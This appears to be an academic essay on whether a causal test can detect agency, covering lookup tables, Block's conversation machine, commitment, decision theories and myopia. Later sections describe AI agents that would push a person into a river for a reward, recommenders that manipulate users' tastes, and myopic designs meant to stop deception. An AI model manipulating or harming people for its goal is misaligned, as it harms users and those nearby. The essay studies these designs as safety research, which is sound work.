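There are four ways for the mouse's position to depend on its heading. It can land where it heads, land on the opposite square, always land on the left, or always land on the right. There are also four ways for the reward to depend on position, since the cheese can be in the right square, the left square, both or neither. That makes sixteen possible worlds. Before each run, the device receives a card stating which two rules are in force, and it looks up its heading:

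| | Cheese on the right | Cheese on the left | Cheese in both | Cheese in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lands where it heads | **right** | **left** | left | left |
| Lands on the opposite square | **left** | **right** | left | left |
| Always lands on the left | left | left | left | left |
| Always lands on the right | left | left | left | left |

The heading matters only in the four worlds in bold, two of which require right and two left. The other twelve entries are a default.

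The tester first looks for arrows into the device's policy. When the device lands where it heads, moving the cheese from right to left changes the entry from right to left, so an arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the policy. When the cheese is on the right, reversing the ice also changes the entry, so another arrow runs from the position's mechanism.

Next, the tester checks which arrows are terminal. The cheese's arrow meets the first condition automatically, as it did for the mouse. For the disconnection check, the tester makes the landing square independent of the heading, which leaves only the bottom two lines of the grid. All eight entries are the same, so the policy stops responding to the cheese, and the cheese's arrow is terminal. To test the ice's arrow, the tester makes the reward independent of position, which leaves only the last two columns. Those eight entries are also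 the same, so the policy stops responding to the ice, and the ice's arrow isn't terminal.

The full test finds the same terminal edges for the lookup table as for the mouse, so it can't distinguish the table from a mouse that works out where to go.

The result depends heavily on the default entries. If the entry for "always lands on the left, cheese on the right" were "right" instead of "left", the device would respond to the cheese after disconnection, and the test would find no agent. The entries in bold matter less. A device with "right" in the top left corner and "left" everywhere else has the same terminal edges as the mouse, even though it misses the cheese in one of the four worlds where its heading matters. The theorem assumes that agents always choose the best policy, but the procedure doesn't check that they do.

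The device doesn't need the card either. Suppose it makes two practice runs, one in each direction, and records whether each led to cheese. It then needs only a four-row table that sends it right if only the run to the right succeeded, and left in the other three cases. This table gives the same heading as the larger one in all sixteen worlds.

### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block raised a similar problem for behavioural definitions of intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

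Block imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation two parties could type in an hour in which one party's contributions all make sense, and store the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After each further sentence from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. If the team has done its job, the machine can reply sensibly to anything. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers.

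The view of intelligence that Block argued against already depended on what a system would have done if its inputs had been different. A condition like this excludes the rock in the pipe, but it doesn't exclude Block's machine, which would respond well in every conversation.

Block inferred that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He claimed only that some kinds of processing rule intelligence out, and was willing to count Martians with very different minds as intelligent. A similar change to the adaptation criterion would exclude systems that adapt only by looking up stored responses, without specifying how an agent must work.

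However, Block was discussing intelligence in the sense of having thought or reason, and agency may require less. Anyone who uses his argument against Kenton and colleagues has to show that agency, too, requires something a lookup table lacks.

### Is the table too big to matter?

One objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build. Block considered a rough estimate that it would have to store 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence is a claim about the concept. The sixteen-entry table doesn't need this defence, since it is small enough to write out in full.

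The table is small only because the mouse's world is small. In a chain of n two-valued variables after the heading, each variable can depend on the one before it in four ways, so the table needs 4^n rows. With ten variables, that is 1,048,576 rows, and the heading matters in only 1,024 of them. With 133 variables, the table has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80). Probabilities also add rows: if the rules can specify any whole percentage, even the mouse's world needs 101^4 rows, or about 104 million.

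A calculation can replace all of these rows. Let a be the probability of landing on the right after heading right, and b the probability of landing on the right after heading left. Let r and l be the chances of finding cheese in the right and left squares. The advantage of heading right is then

(a − b)(r − l).

A device that goes right when this is positive, and left otherwise, matches all sixteen entries and also works on slippery ice. Each extra variable in the chain adds one more factor to the product, so the program stays short while the table grows.

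This difference in length matters for Scott Garrabrant's 2019 question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) tries to turn the question into a theorem. Altair provisionally describes agent-like structure as a model of the world, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of what the agent values. Altair hopes to show that any policy that performs well enough in enough environments must have a structure close to this. Nobody has yet stated the theorem precisely, and the wiki entry *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture".

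Lookup tables are an immediate problem because any policy that performs well could be copied into a table with no such structure. Altair suggests two ways to exclude them. One is to limit the length of the policy's description, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations. The other is to test the policy in a wider range of environments, until one produces a sequence that isn't in the table.

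Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, quantifies the first idea by calculating the minimum size of a table that stores every input and output separately and gives the most common entries the shortest codes. By this formula, the sixteen-entry table takes up at least 105 bits, and the table for a ten-variable chain about 23 million bits, or nearly 3 megabytes. A device that gave the right heading in all million or so worlds with a program shorter than that table couldn't be just a lookup table.

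But a length limit doesn't help much in the mouse's world. A table of 105 bits may well be shorter than a program that does the multiplication, and Harwood notes that when there are few inputs, storing the answers can be the shorter option. A length limit would therefore bring back the problem with very simple choices that Kenton and colleagues found in Orseau and colleagues' definition.

Block objected more generally to this kind of repair. A definition that requires a system to avoid an explosion in size is no longer purely behavioural, because it refers to what happens inside the system. It is also hard to set the requirement at the right level. If the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a cleverly compressed table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might fail to qualify.

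Testing in more environments fits the adaptation criterion better, because the tester still only has to observe behaviour. Altair's example is a maze without loops, where keeping to the left wall always leads to the exit, so success there is weak evidence of agency. The mouse's world is similarly easy. But every finite system eventually meets a situation it can't handle, and a person would struggle with a chain of 133 rules too. Passing a wide range of tests is therefore good evidence that a system isn't a table, but it doesn't provide a cut-off for a definition.

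### Who did the optimising?

Another reply is that the table only records the work of whoever filled it in. This resembles the creation-process reply about the thermostat, but the table passes the test without counting its designers, while the thermostat does not. The full test does not exclude systems whose responses someone else prepared.

A rule that excludes the lookup table would have to spare systems that got their abilities from others but use them independently. Block considered the objection that his argument would credit any intelligent machine's intelligence to its programmers. He replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whereas the conversation machine's programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compared the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves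 to the other. The games may be brilliant, but they are not evidence of the player's ability.

This works well for a table that a person filled in by hand. But in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) pointed out that if researchers had a program that modelled a human mind, they could automatically convert it into a table of its responses, without anyone having to think of each one. McDermott argued that we should treat the table as an optimised version of the program and credit it with whatever mental states we credited to the original.

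The mouse's table could have come about in the same way. A computer could work out (a − b)(r − l) for each of the sixteen cards and store the results, as engineers do to save time. If the device that does the multiplication is an agent, it would be odd for it to stop being one when it starts storing its answers. But someone who is sure the table isn't an agent can use the same argument to conclude that a device that multiplies two numbers isn't one either. That conclusion is at least as plausible in such a small world.

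The table may also have arisen without any optimising. Someone who filled in the sixteen entries by tossing a coin would produce exactly this table once in every 65,536 attempts on average. The table would then suit all sixteen worlds by accident, just as the rock suits its one pipe. With a million rows, such an accident would be so unlikely that we could safely infer that something had optimised the table, though perhaps long before the test.

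### Is the right behaviour enough?

One can also accept that the table is an agent. On Dennett's view, as MacDermott and colleagues describe it, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The sixteen-entry table heads for the cheese whenever its choice of direction matters, and anyone who knows this can predict its choices in those cases without seeing the table. Attributing a goal saves little effort with sixteen entries but a lot with a million, so on this view a large table is a better candidate for agency than a small one.

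The wording of "Discovering Agents" allows this reading. The paper puts "expects" and "knew" in quotation marks when it says that an agent expects an outcome, or would act differently if it knew that the world was different. On this reading, the table is an unusual agent but not a false positive. It is a false positive for anyone who thinks, like Adlam and colleagues, that an agent has to compare the likely consequences of its options.

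People who care only about behaviour still have a reason to examine a system's structure, because it can help predict what the system will do outside the range of the tests. In the comments on the lookup-table post, Harwood compares two AI systems that perform equally well in training, one of which calculates a good strategy while the other looks it up. The two may behave very differently in new situations. A commenter replied that real programs mostly mix tables with calculation, so it is more useful to ask which algorithm a program uses than whether it is a table. Neither point helps the full test within the tested range, where the table and the mouse always do the same thing.

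### Mechanism or ordinary input?

The table passes the full test only if the rules on its card count as mechanisms. One could instead treat the card as something the device observes, like the position of the cheese in the two-row table. The device's policy would then be the whole grid, which never changes, so the device would fail the test like any other frozen policy.

This is an instance of a broader objection from MacDermott and colleagues. In their version of the mouse example, the cheese's position is an ordinary variable that affects both where the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. They argue that this model has the same causal structure as the one in "Discovering Agents", where the cheese's placement is a mechanism. Yet the algorithm finds an agent only in the model that uses the label "mechanism", and Kenton and colleagues don't define that label.

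The thermometer example showed that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on which variables the modeller includes. The labelling problem is more serious because two modellers can include the same variables, agree about every causal influence, and still disagree about whether there is an agent.

For repeated trials, Kenton and colleagues offer a partial answer by distinguishing mechanisms from values according to how long a change lasts. This works for a mouse that learns only from earlier rounds. But the device with the card responds just as well to a rule that lasts one round as to one that lasts a thousand, so how long a rule lasts can't determine which label is right.

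A more promising approach is to count as a mechanism anything that determines how the results of an action depend on the action. The card describes rules of this kind. The test would then cover many simple reflexes, but the disconnection check would exclude most of them. For example, a toy car that steers towards a lamp keeps turning its wheels towards the lamp after someone lifts the car off the floor. The sixteen-entry table still passes, because it has entries for the worlds in which its heading makes no difference.

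Alternatively, one could decide that nothing a system receives as input counts as a mechanism. That would exclude the table, but it would also exclude people, because a tester's explanation of what has changed is an input too. A person who hears that the ice now works in reverse and heads the other way could also be described as following one fixed rule from messages to actions. So relabelling the card as an input doesn't save the full test from this counterexample unless something about how the person uses the information justifies treating them differently.

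MacDermott and colleagues avoid the labelling problem by scoring how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, without singling out any variable as a mechanism. But two systems that behave identically get identical scores, so their measure doesn't distinguish the table from the mouse either.

The labelling problem also affects whether frozen neural networks count as agents. A network that takes in only the current state of its environment is like the two-row table, and its policy can change only through retraining. But some networks also take in a record of what has happened so far. Large language models can change their approach to a task after reading an error message, even though the weights they learned in training stay the same. This is called in-context learning, and the four-row table with its two practice runs is a small example of it. If the policy is the complete rule from everything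 the network has read to what it does next, the policy is frozen and the network isn't an agent. If the policy is the rule the network follows after reading the record, the policy can adapt without retraining.

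## Does the test miss agents who have committed themselves?

A frozen program can't change its policy, and people sometimes deliberately put themselves in the same position. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. While the song lasts, he stays at the mast no matter what would happen if he left. His policy doesn't adapt, even though he has an excellent reason for being there.

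Being tied up is one of four ways in which an agent can fail to adapt. Kenton and colleagues say their procedure will find a decision under certain conditions, and each of the four ways breaks a different one of those conditions.

| Why the agent doesn't adapt | Example | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It is bound | Ulysses at the mast | The policy can respond |
| It has resolved not to reconsider | Someone who has sworn off drink and no longer weighs up each occasion | The outcome shapes the agent's behaviour |
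| It values the act itself | A witness who won't lie, whatever follows | The model includes the utility, or a variable on the way to it |
| Its choice is best under every change tried | A prisoner who always does better by confessing | Some available change alters the best policy |

### A choice that is best every time

The prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the least troubling case. Alice and Bob each serve one year if both keep quiet and two years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Alice does better by confessing, whatever Bob does. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, raise the sentence for a double confession to three years and note that any sentence under five would leave the best choices unchanged. A tester who tried only those changes would see no adaptation. But if the sentence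 rose to six years, Alice would do better to keep quiet when Bob confesses.

As with the mouse when only some of the cheese moved, this is a fault in the experiment, not the definition. A tester who can install any deterministic rule can normally reverse which action is best for the agent. One action can be best under every such rule only if the tester can't reverse the link between that action and what the agent values.

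### Valuing the act itself

The test can miss an honest witness, who still tells the truth when the tester changes how the jury reacts or how long the defendant spends in prison. The witness values the act itself, but the formal framework can't represent an action as its own utility because it doesn't allow an arrow from a variable to itself.

If the model included a variable for whether the witness told the truth, the tester could reverse that variable's link to the testimony only by making a true statement count as a lie. Kenton and colleagues advise against such variables because the variables in a causal model should be logically independent.

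Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, avoid this difficulty by treating a utility as a function of the model's variables rather than a variable itself. The utility can then depend directly on the act, so the witness counts as an agent that always does what its utility recommends. But the rock in the pipe also counts as an agent, one that values being exactly its present size. Jørgensen and colleagues recognise that anything counts as an agent if we may choose its utility freely, so they define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This definition excludes both the rock and the witness.

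Few people are as strict as this witness. Someone who would lie to save a life responds when the stakes are high enough, so the full test finds a decision, although it identifies the life rather than honesty as the utility. Some values that seem to be about acts are really about what those acts lead to. A vegetarian who orders the soup will order something else if the tester has it made with beef stock and tells them. The remaining false negatives are agents with an absolute rule about an act itself, whatever it leads to. Leventov's suggestion of replacing "agent" with "consequentialist" handles these cases well, since nobody would call the witness a consequentialist.

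### An incumbent that binds itself

Commitment is harder to set aside because people usually commit themselves for the sake of the results. Economists often illustrate this with an incumbent monopolist and a rival deciding whether to enter its market. Suppose that if the rival stays out, the incumbent gets 2 and the rival gets 0. If the rival enters and the incumbent accommodates it, each gets 1. If the rival enters and the incumbent fights a price war, the incumbent gets 0 and the rival gets −1.

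An incumbent that is free to choose will accommodate a rival, because it gets 1 by accommodating and 0 by starting a price war. The rival can work this out, so it enters. But suppose the incumbent first installs a pricing system that nobody can switch off and that starts a price war whenever a rival enters. If the rival knows this, it stays out, and the incumbent gets 2.

Suppose the tester raises the incumbent's payoff from fighting to 1.5 and tells everyone. The free incumbent switches from accommodating to fighting. The bound incumbent was already going to fight, and would still fight if the payoff fell to −10. Its policy doesn't respond to any mechanism, so it isn't an agent under either the adaptation criterion or the full test.

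This result follows from the usual way of drawing commitment in a causal graph. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) treats a change to a player's decision rule as replacing the way that rule is selected. Mishra and colleagues represent commitment as a change of this kind. It fixes the rule and removes the arrows into it, which are what the full test looks for.

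The answer changes if the tester intervenes earlier and the model includes the choice of whether to install the pricing system. Installing it gives the incumbent 2, and staying free gives 1. If rivals would enter regardless, installing it would give 0 and staying free would still give 1, so the incumbent would adapt by choosing not to bind itself, rather than by changing its response.

This earlier choice also passes the full test. If having the market to itself were worth only 0.5, the incumbent would stay free and share the market for 1, so the choice responds to the rule for the payoff. The edge is terminal because the payoff affects nothing else in the model, and because the incumbent would have no reason to choose differently when payoffs changed if installing the system had no effect on the rival or on the later response.

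Even the details of a commitment can adapt. In a game that Mishra and colleagues take from Letchford and Conitzer, a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T always gives the leader 1 more than B, so without a commitment the follower expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. A leader who publicly commits to B gets 3, because the follower then prefers R. The leader can do even better by committing to play T with some probability p. The follower then expects p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so it plays R if p is at most 2/3 (assuming it breaks ties in the leader's favour). When the follower plays R, the leader expects 3 + p, so the best commitment is p = 2/3, which gives the leader about 3.67. If the follower's payoff from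 B and R rose from 2 to 3, the limit would rise to 3/4, and a careful leader would commit to that instead.

The commitment works only because the follower knows about it. If the leader secretly commits to B, the follower still plays L and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues give this payoff as 2, but the payoffs in their game make it 1.)

Appealing to the agent's earlier choice to commit resembles the creation-process reply about the thermostat. But the thermostat's goal came from its designers, whereas the firm bound itself, so the reply doesn't rely on anyone else's agency. As with the thermometer, though, the answer depends on what the model includes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues accept this in *Agency from a causal perspective*. They don't count a completely paralysed person as an agent in their sense, and they say that a man whose garden sprinkler breaks has no agency in a model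 that covers only the sprinkler, though he may still be able to walk around his garden. Similarly, Ulysses has no agency in a model whose only action is leaving the mast, but he has it in a model that includes his orders to the crew.

### Threats that nobody enforces

An incumbent without such a pricing system might resolve to fight if a rival enters. If the rival believes this and stays out, neither firm could gain by changing its policy alone, because the threat costs nothing while the rival stays out. Game theorists call such a pair of policies a Nash equilibrium.

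The theorem makes a stricter assumption, that the agent chooses a best response in every situation, including those that never arise. Game theorists call this subgame-perfect play. Once the rival has entered, fighting gives the incumbent 0 and accommodating gives it 1, so the incumbent must accommodate. The theorem therefore covers only incumbents that would abandon their threat to fight if the rival entered.

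Kenton and colleagues' example of a red player whose action directly affects only the blue player's payoff shows what this leaves out. Suppose blue gets 1 for going the same way as red, and red gets 1 if blue goes right, whichever way red goes. If blue knows that red's policy is to go right, blue will go right too. Red's policy therefore influences blue's policy and, through blue's action, red's own payoff.

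Kenton and colleagues notice this path but say that their assumptions rule out agents that use it. If red takes blue's policy as given, both directions are equally good for red, and the tie-breaking assumption makes red always choose the same one. They leave open which agents learn to influence others through their policies and how to detect such agents.

The test may also miss red because the tester holds all the other mechanisms fixed, including blue's policy, when checking whether red's policy responds to red's payoff. A red player who knows this has no reason to prefer either direction, even if it would have skilfully influenced blue in the real game.

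Jørgensen and colleagues define agency relative to an adjustable standard of rationality, which could be best response or "first mover rationality". A first mover chooses on the assumption that the others will then respond as well as they can. In their example, two players each get 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. Best-response players can get stuck at 0, since neither gains by switching alone, but two first movers with accurate beliefs about each other choose 1. By the first-mover standard, it is rational for the red player to go right and for the incumbent to threaten a price war.

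The full test would detect a red player who was a first mover of this kind. As Jørgensen and colleagues define it, a first mover goes on assuming that the other player will respond, even after the tester has fixed the other player's policy. Red would therefore still change direction when its payoff changed, but only because of this false belief.

The incumbent who resolves to fight is easier to detect, because fighting affects its own payoff. Suppose it learns of each change before it makes its resolution, and the tester makes the rival enter every time. The incumbent then has no one to deter, so it resolves to accommodate when its payoff from fighting is 0 and to fight when that payoff is 1.5. It therefore passes the test, even though it would violate the theorem's assumption in the original game.

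The full test misses only an incumbent that resolved, before the changes, to fight and refuses to reconsider. If nothing could make it reconsider, its resolution works just like the pricing system, and the tester has to go back to when it made the resolution. But most resolutions have limits. Someone who has resolved to run every morning will stay at home with a broken leg, so the tester only needs to find a large enough change.

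### Acting as one would have committed to act

According to some theories of rational choice, an agent should keep a resolution even when nothing forces it to and breaking the resolution would turn out better for it. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) compare six theories using the same kind of graph as the full test.

One of their examples has two transparent boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the second. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box if you saw the million there. If you see the million, taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000. But the predictor usually leaves the second box empty for people who would take both, so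 they get $11,000 on average. Someone who committed in advance to leaving the $1,000 whenever the million was there would get $990,010 on average.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that you can do equally well without binding yourself, if you act as you would ideally have committed to act. In the graph, this means choosing a whole decision rule instead of a single action, and evaluating it while ignoring what you have already observed. They call theories that do this "updateless".

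The theories also differ in how they connect a choice to its results. Evidential theories treat the choice as evidence about the rest of the world, and causal theories count only what it causes. Functional theories treat it as settling what every copy of the same decision procedure does. The table also includes the original Newcomb's problem, in which the second box is opaque, and a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program with the same code as the chooser.

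| Theory | Opaque box | Transparent box, full | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | second box only | both boxes | keep quiet |
| Causal | both boxes | both boxes | confess |
| Functional, updateful | second box only | both boxes | keep quiet |
| Evidential, updateless | second box only | second box only | keep quiet |
| Causal, updateless | second box only | second box only | confess |
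| Functional, updateless | second box only | second box only | keep quiet |

An updateless agent who leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem does adapt, although it seems to ignore the effects of its action. It would take both boxes if a coin toss, rather than a prediction, had decided where the money went. It chooses based on the effects of its policy, which influences the prediction even though the action comes too late to do so. The adaptation criterion covers only the effects of actions, so it describes this agent's reasons incompletely.

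The full test still finds the agent. When the tester fixes the predictor's behaviour, the policy can no longer affect what is in the boxes, so the agent takes both. If the tester then adds a large fine for taking both, the agent takes only one. The test can't distinguish this agent from one that would always have taken both boxes in the original problem, but it was designed to find agents, not to identify their decision theories.

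### When something would prevent the change

In every case of commitment, something about the agent's present situation explains why it doesn't adapt. A harder problem arises when the agent acts freely and something would interfere only if it tried to act differently.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such a case in 1969, as an objection to the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to do something and will make him do it, but only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

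The same story is also a problem for the adaptation criterion. Suppose Jones walks home over a bridge because it is the quickest way, and Black wants him to use the bridge. If the tester closed half the bridge and told Jones about the queue, Jones would start to choose the road, but Black would step in and make him cross the bridge anyway. No change in the effects of Jones's choice would make him do anything else. Yet Jones is actually crossing the bridge for a reason of his own, without any interference from Black.

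Philosophers have found similar problems with defining dispositions by what would happen in a test. For example, one might define a live wire as one from which current would flow on contact with a conductor. In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin imagined a device that makes a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. In *Dispositions and Antidotes* (1998), Alexander Bird added cases in which the disposition remains but something blocks its effect. A poison is still poisonous when the person who swallowed it takes an antidote in time. Black works like an antidote, whereas a mouse that fainted whenever the tester changed the ice would be like Martin's wire.

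Such cases can also produce false positives. Suppose a toy car is driving straight towards a ramp with its steering locked, and a child is watching with a remote control that can override the lock. If someone moved the ramp, the child would steer the car towards it. The car's path would adapt, even though nothing currently steering the car responds to the ramp's position.

### Testing the process that actually operates

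A natural reply is to test only the process that actually produces the behaviour. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea for moral responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold fixed the process that led to the act and ask whether it would respond to reasons in other circumstances. Once we leave Black out, Jones passes because his own deliberation would respond to the queue on the bridge. The car fails once we leave the child out, since its locked steering would not respond to the ramp.

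The full test can already do this if the model includes the person who might interfere. If Black is in the model, the tester can set him to never interfere and then watch Jones respond to the bridge, and one such response is enough. When the child is included, the car's rule (obey the remote control, or else go straight) stays the same, and the child's policy responds to the ramp. So Frankfurt's case is a counterexample to the one-line definition, but it counts against the full test only if the modeller leaves Black out.

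The reply works less well when the obstacle is part of the agent. If an incumbent has resolved to fight and won't reconsider, the process behind its behaviour could include only carrying out that resolution, which doesn't respond to payoffs, or also the deliberation that led to it, which does. Nothing in the reply determines how far back the process goes. If it can go back as far as we like, the process behind a thermostat's behaviour will include the thermostat's designers.

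The reply may also require the tester to look inside the system to find out which process is operating, as with the lookup table, whereas the full test was supposed to need only experiments. The tester can handle outside interference by adding a variable to the model, but handling a resolution requires a theory of which earlier choices count as part of the present one, and a causal graph doesn't provide that.

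## Does the test miss short-sighted, uninformed or habitual agents?

Unlike someone who makes a binding commitment, a myopic, or short-sighted, agent ignores everything that happens after a certain point, so its policy can't respond to changes in what happens after that point.

Suppose an agent that cares only about immediate payment chooses between A, which pays 1 now, and B, which pays nothing now and 10 later. It picks A. It would still pick A if B's later payment rose to 1,000, so it fails to adapt to a large change in the effects of B. But it would switch to B if B paid 2 now.

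In a model with the choice and both payments, the full test classifies this case correctly. The agent's policy responds to the rule for the immediate payment and ignores the rule for the later one. If the immediate payment no longer depends on the choice, the agent takes the first option in its fixed order, and its policy stops responding to the immediate payment's rule. The test therefore labels the immediate payment a utility and the later payment chance.

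The test misses a short-sighted agent only if the model leaves out the immediate payment. For example, a researcher who recorded only people's wealth at 65 might find that a worker who spends every pay cheque responds to nothing. The researcher can fix this by recording what the worker spends. The honest witness posed a similar problem, but the missing variable in that case was hard to add to the model.

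### How short-sighted is too short-sighted?

Most agents give the future some weight. Economists represent this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a payment's value once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, B's later payment of 10 is worth 9 now, so the agent picks B. It switches to A if B's payment falls below about 1.11, or if the payment of 10 is 22 or more steps away.

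The myopic agent has a discount factor of 0. Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, call such agents "time-limited myopic" and describe them as having a discount rate of zero. (Economists would normally use that phrase for the opposite case, someone who values the future as much as the present, because their discount rate measures how fast value falls with delay.)

The full test detects any agent with a discount factor above zero, because it varies the immediate payments as well as the later ones. An agent with a discount factor of 0.05 values B's later payment of 10 at only 0.5, so it picks A. It would still pick A if that payment rose to 15, which makes it look myopic. But if A and B both pay nothing now, it picks whichever pays more later. The test gives the same result for discount factors of 0.05 and 0.9.

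A short-sighted system can also come from a process that responds to the long run. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a simulation of this kind that David Krueger and colleagues designed. A group of programs recommends articles to users, and each program learns to predict what a user will click on now. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful programs replace the least successful ones. Users gradually become more interested in whatever they see, so a program that makes its users' tastes more predictable gets more clicks later and is copied more often.

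No program in the simulation has to plan ahead for this to happen. If users' tastes stopped shifting, the copying would favour different programs, so the programs and the copying together adapt to a long-term effect that each program alone does not account for. Including the creation process made the thermostat count as an agent. Here it changes the agent's apparent goal from clicks now to clicks over a longer period.

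### Ignoring one route to a goal

An agent can also ignore some of the ways its actions have effects, however soon those effects occur. Farquhar and colleagues designed AI agents this way to stop them from manipulating people. Their method, the path-specific objective, scores an action only by the effects it has through approved causal paths.

In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can always get there the long way, but by then the ice cream has melted and is worth only 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can push the person into a river and take the short way. An ordinary agent does this and gets 10. The path-specific agent scores each action as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so it takes the long way and gets 1.

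If the tester changes the world so that barging no longer moves the person, the ordinary agent switches to the long way. The path-specific agent already takes the long way, so its policy doesn't change. But if the tester makes the short way worth 10 even with someone standing on it, the path-specific agent switches to the short way. The full test therefore finds a decision and a utility for both agents. The only difference is that no arrow runs from the mechanism of the person's position to the path-specific agent's policy.

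The agent does take the short way if the person falls into the river for some other reason. In one version it acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes knocks the person in by accident and then takes the short way. This version gets 1.43 on average, compared with 1 for the version that never acts at random. The agent's policy is the same throughout (take the short way if it's clear, otherwise go round), and only its observation changes.

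The full test finds this agent even though it violates the theorem's best-response assumption by settling for 1 when it could get 10.

When a system's objective comes from data, it is harder to be sure that the system ignores a route. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender that aims for clicks as predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. Everitt and colleagues argued in 2021 that such a system has no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. If the developers fitted them to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy.

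The recommender would then meet the adaptation criterion for a route its designers meant to exclude. The full test would draw no direct arrow from people's reactions into the policy, because it holds the rule for predicted clicks fixed. It would draw an arrow from the reactions into that rule and another from the rule into the policy. Kenton and colleagues treat this chain as a sign that the system may be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

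### An agent that thinks it can't influence anyone

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, go further and cut every route that passes through another agent. An agent that follows LCDT ("lonely causal decision theory") starts with a causal model of its situation and cuts the last link in every path from its current choice to anyone else's choice, or to a later choice of its own. It assigns fixed probabilities to those other choices, then picks the action with the best remaining consequences. This is meant to prevent deception, since an agent has no reason to deceive people if it plans as though its actions won't affect their decisions.

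Suppose a robot wants a door open and can either press a button or ask a guard. An LCDT robot presses the button, and keeps doing so however helpful the guard becomes. If the tester rewires the button to lock the door, the robot stops pressing it, so the full test identifies it as an agent. But if there is no button, the robot can only get the door opened by asking the guard, and it has no preference between asking and staying silent. Its policy then doesn't respond to any change in the effects of its actions, so the full test detects no decision.

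This last result is defensible because the robot has a goal that it would pursue in other circumstances, but it isn't pursuing that goal by asking or by staying silent. Shimi and Hubinger accept the practical drawback that the agent can't even ask someone to open a door.

An LCDT agent can still take future rewards into account, despite the "myopic" in the title. In the two-step choice, it picks B if the 10 arrives without further action by anyone. If the agent has to collect the money itself, it treats that later choice as outside its control and uses a fixed estimate of how likely it is to do so. B is still the better choice if that estimate is above 10%.

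An LCDT agent also needs a model that labels the other agents. If its model represents the guard as a collection of muscles and nerves, with no part labelled as an agent, the LCDT agent will manipulate the guard like any other mechanism. If the adaptation criterion supplied the labels, a guard who opened the door from unbreakable habit wouldn't be labelled an agent, and would lose the protection that LCDT was supposed to provide.

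### Agents that never hear of the change

The LCDT robot plans as if asking the guard would make no difference. Other agents fail to respond because they don't know what their actions do. Suppose a woman takes a vitamin pill every morning for a deficiency, and she keeps taking the pills after a factory error replaces the vitamin with chalk. As with the mouse whose cheese moved for a single morning, this isn't a false negative, because Kenton and colleagues require that the system can learn of the change.

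But this requirement could make the definition unfalsifiable. Whenever something fails to adapt, a defender can say that it would have adapted if it had known about the change. One could even say this of the rock in the pipe, since we can't tell what a rock would do if it knew that the pipe had widened.

The claim that some way of informing a system would make it adapt is almost impossible to refute, because there is always another way to try. One could fit the rock with a sensor and a motor, for example, though it would then be a different system. The definition is testable if the tester decides in advance how the system will learn of the change and how long it will have to adapt, such as 200 rounds under the new rule. Kenton and colleagues describe such a procedure for the mouse, but in general they require only that the policy can respond.

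No single procedure suits every agent. A man with amnesia so severe that he forgot each round as soon as it ended would learn nothing from 200 rounds, but he would change his choice at once if someone explained the new rule just before he made it. A mouse would need the rounds because it couldn't understand the explanation. So someone has to judge, without help from the definition, which procedure gives a particular system a fair chance.

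Another safeguard is to check what the agent knows separately from what it does. In 1992 the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a new kind of food. When he later made them hungry and tested them without delivering any food, they pressed no faster than before. Rats that had also eaten the food while hungry, away from the lever, did press faster. The first group hadn't yet learned how good the food was when they were hungry, so their failure to press faster didn't show that they were pressing without a goal.

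We can ask people what they believe. If the woman with the chalk pills has heard about the error but doesn't believe it, her disbelief explains why she keeps taking them. If she does believe it and has no other reason to take the pills, a defender of the definition can no longer say that she didn't know. Psychologists who study habits try to create this second situation.

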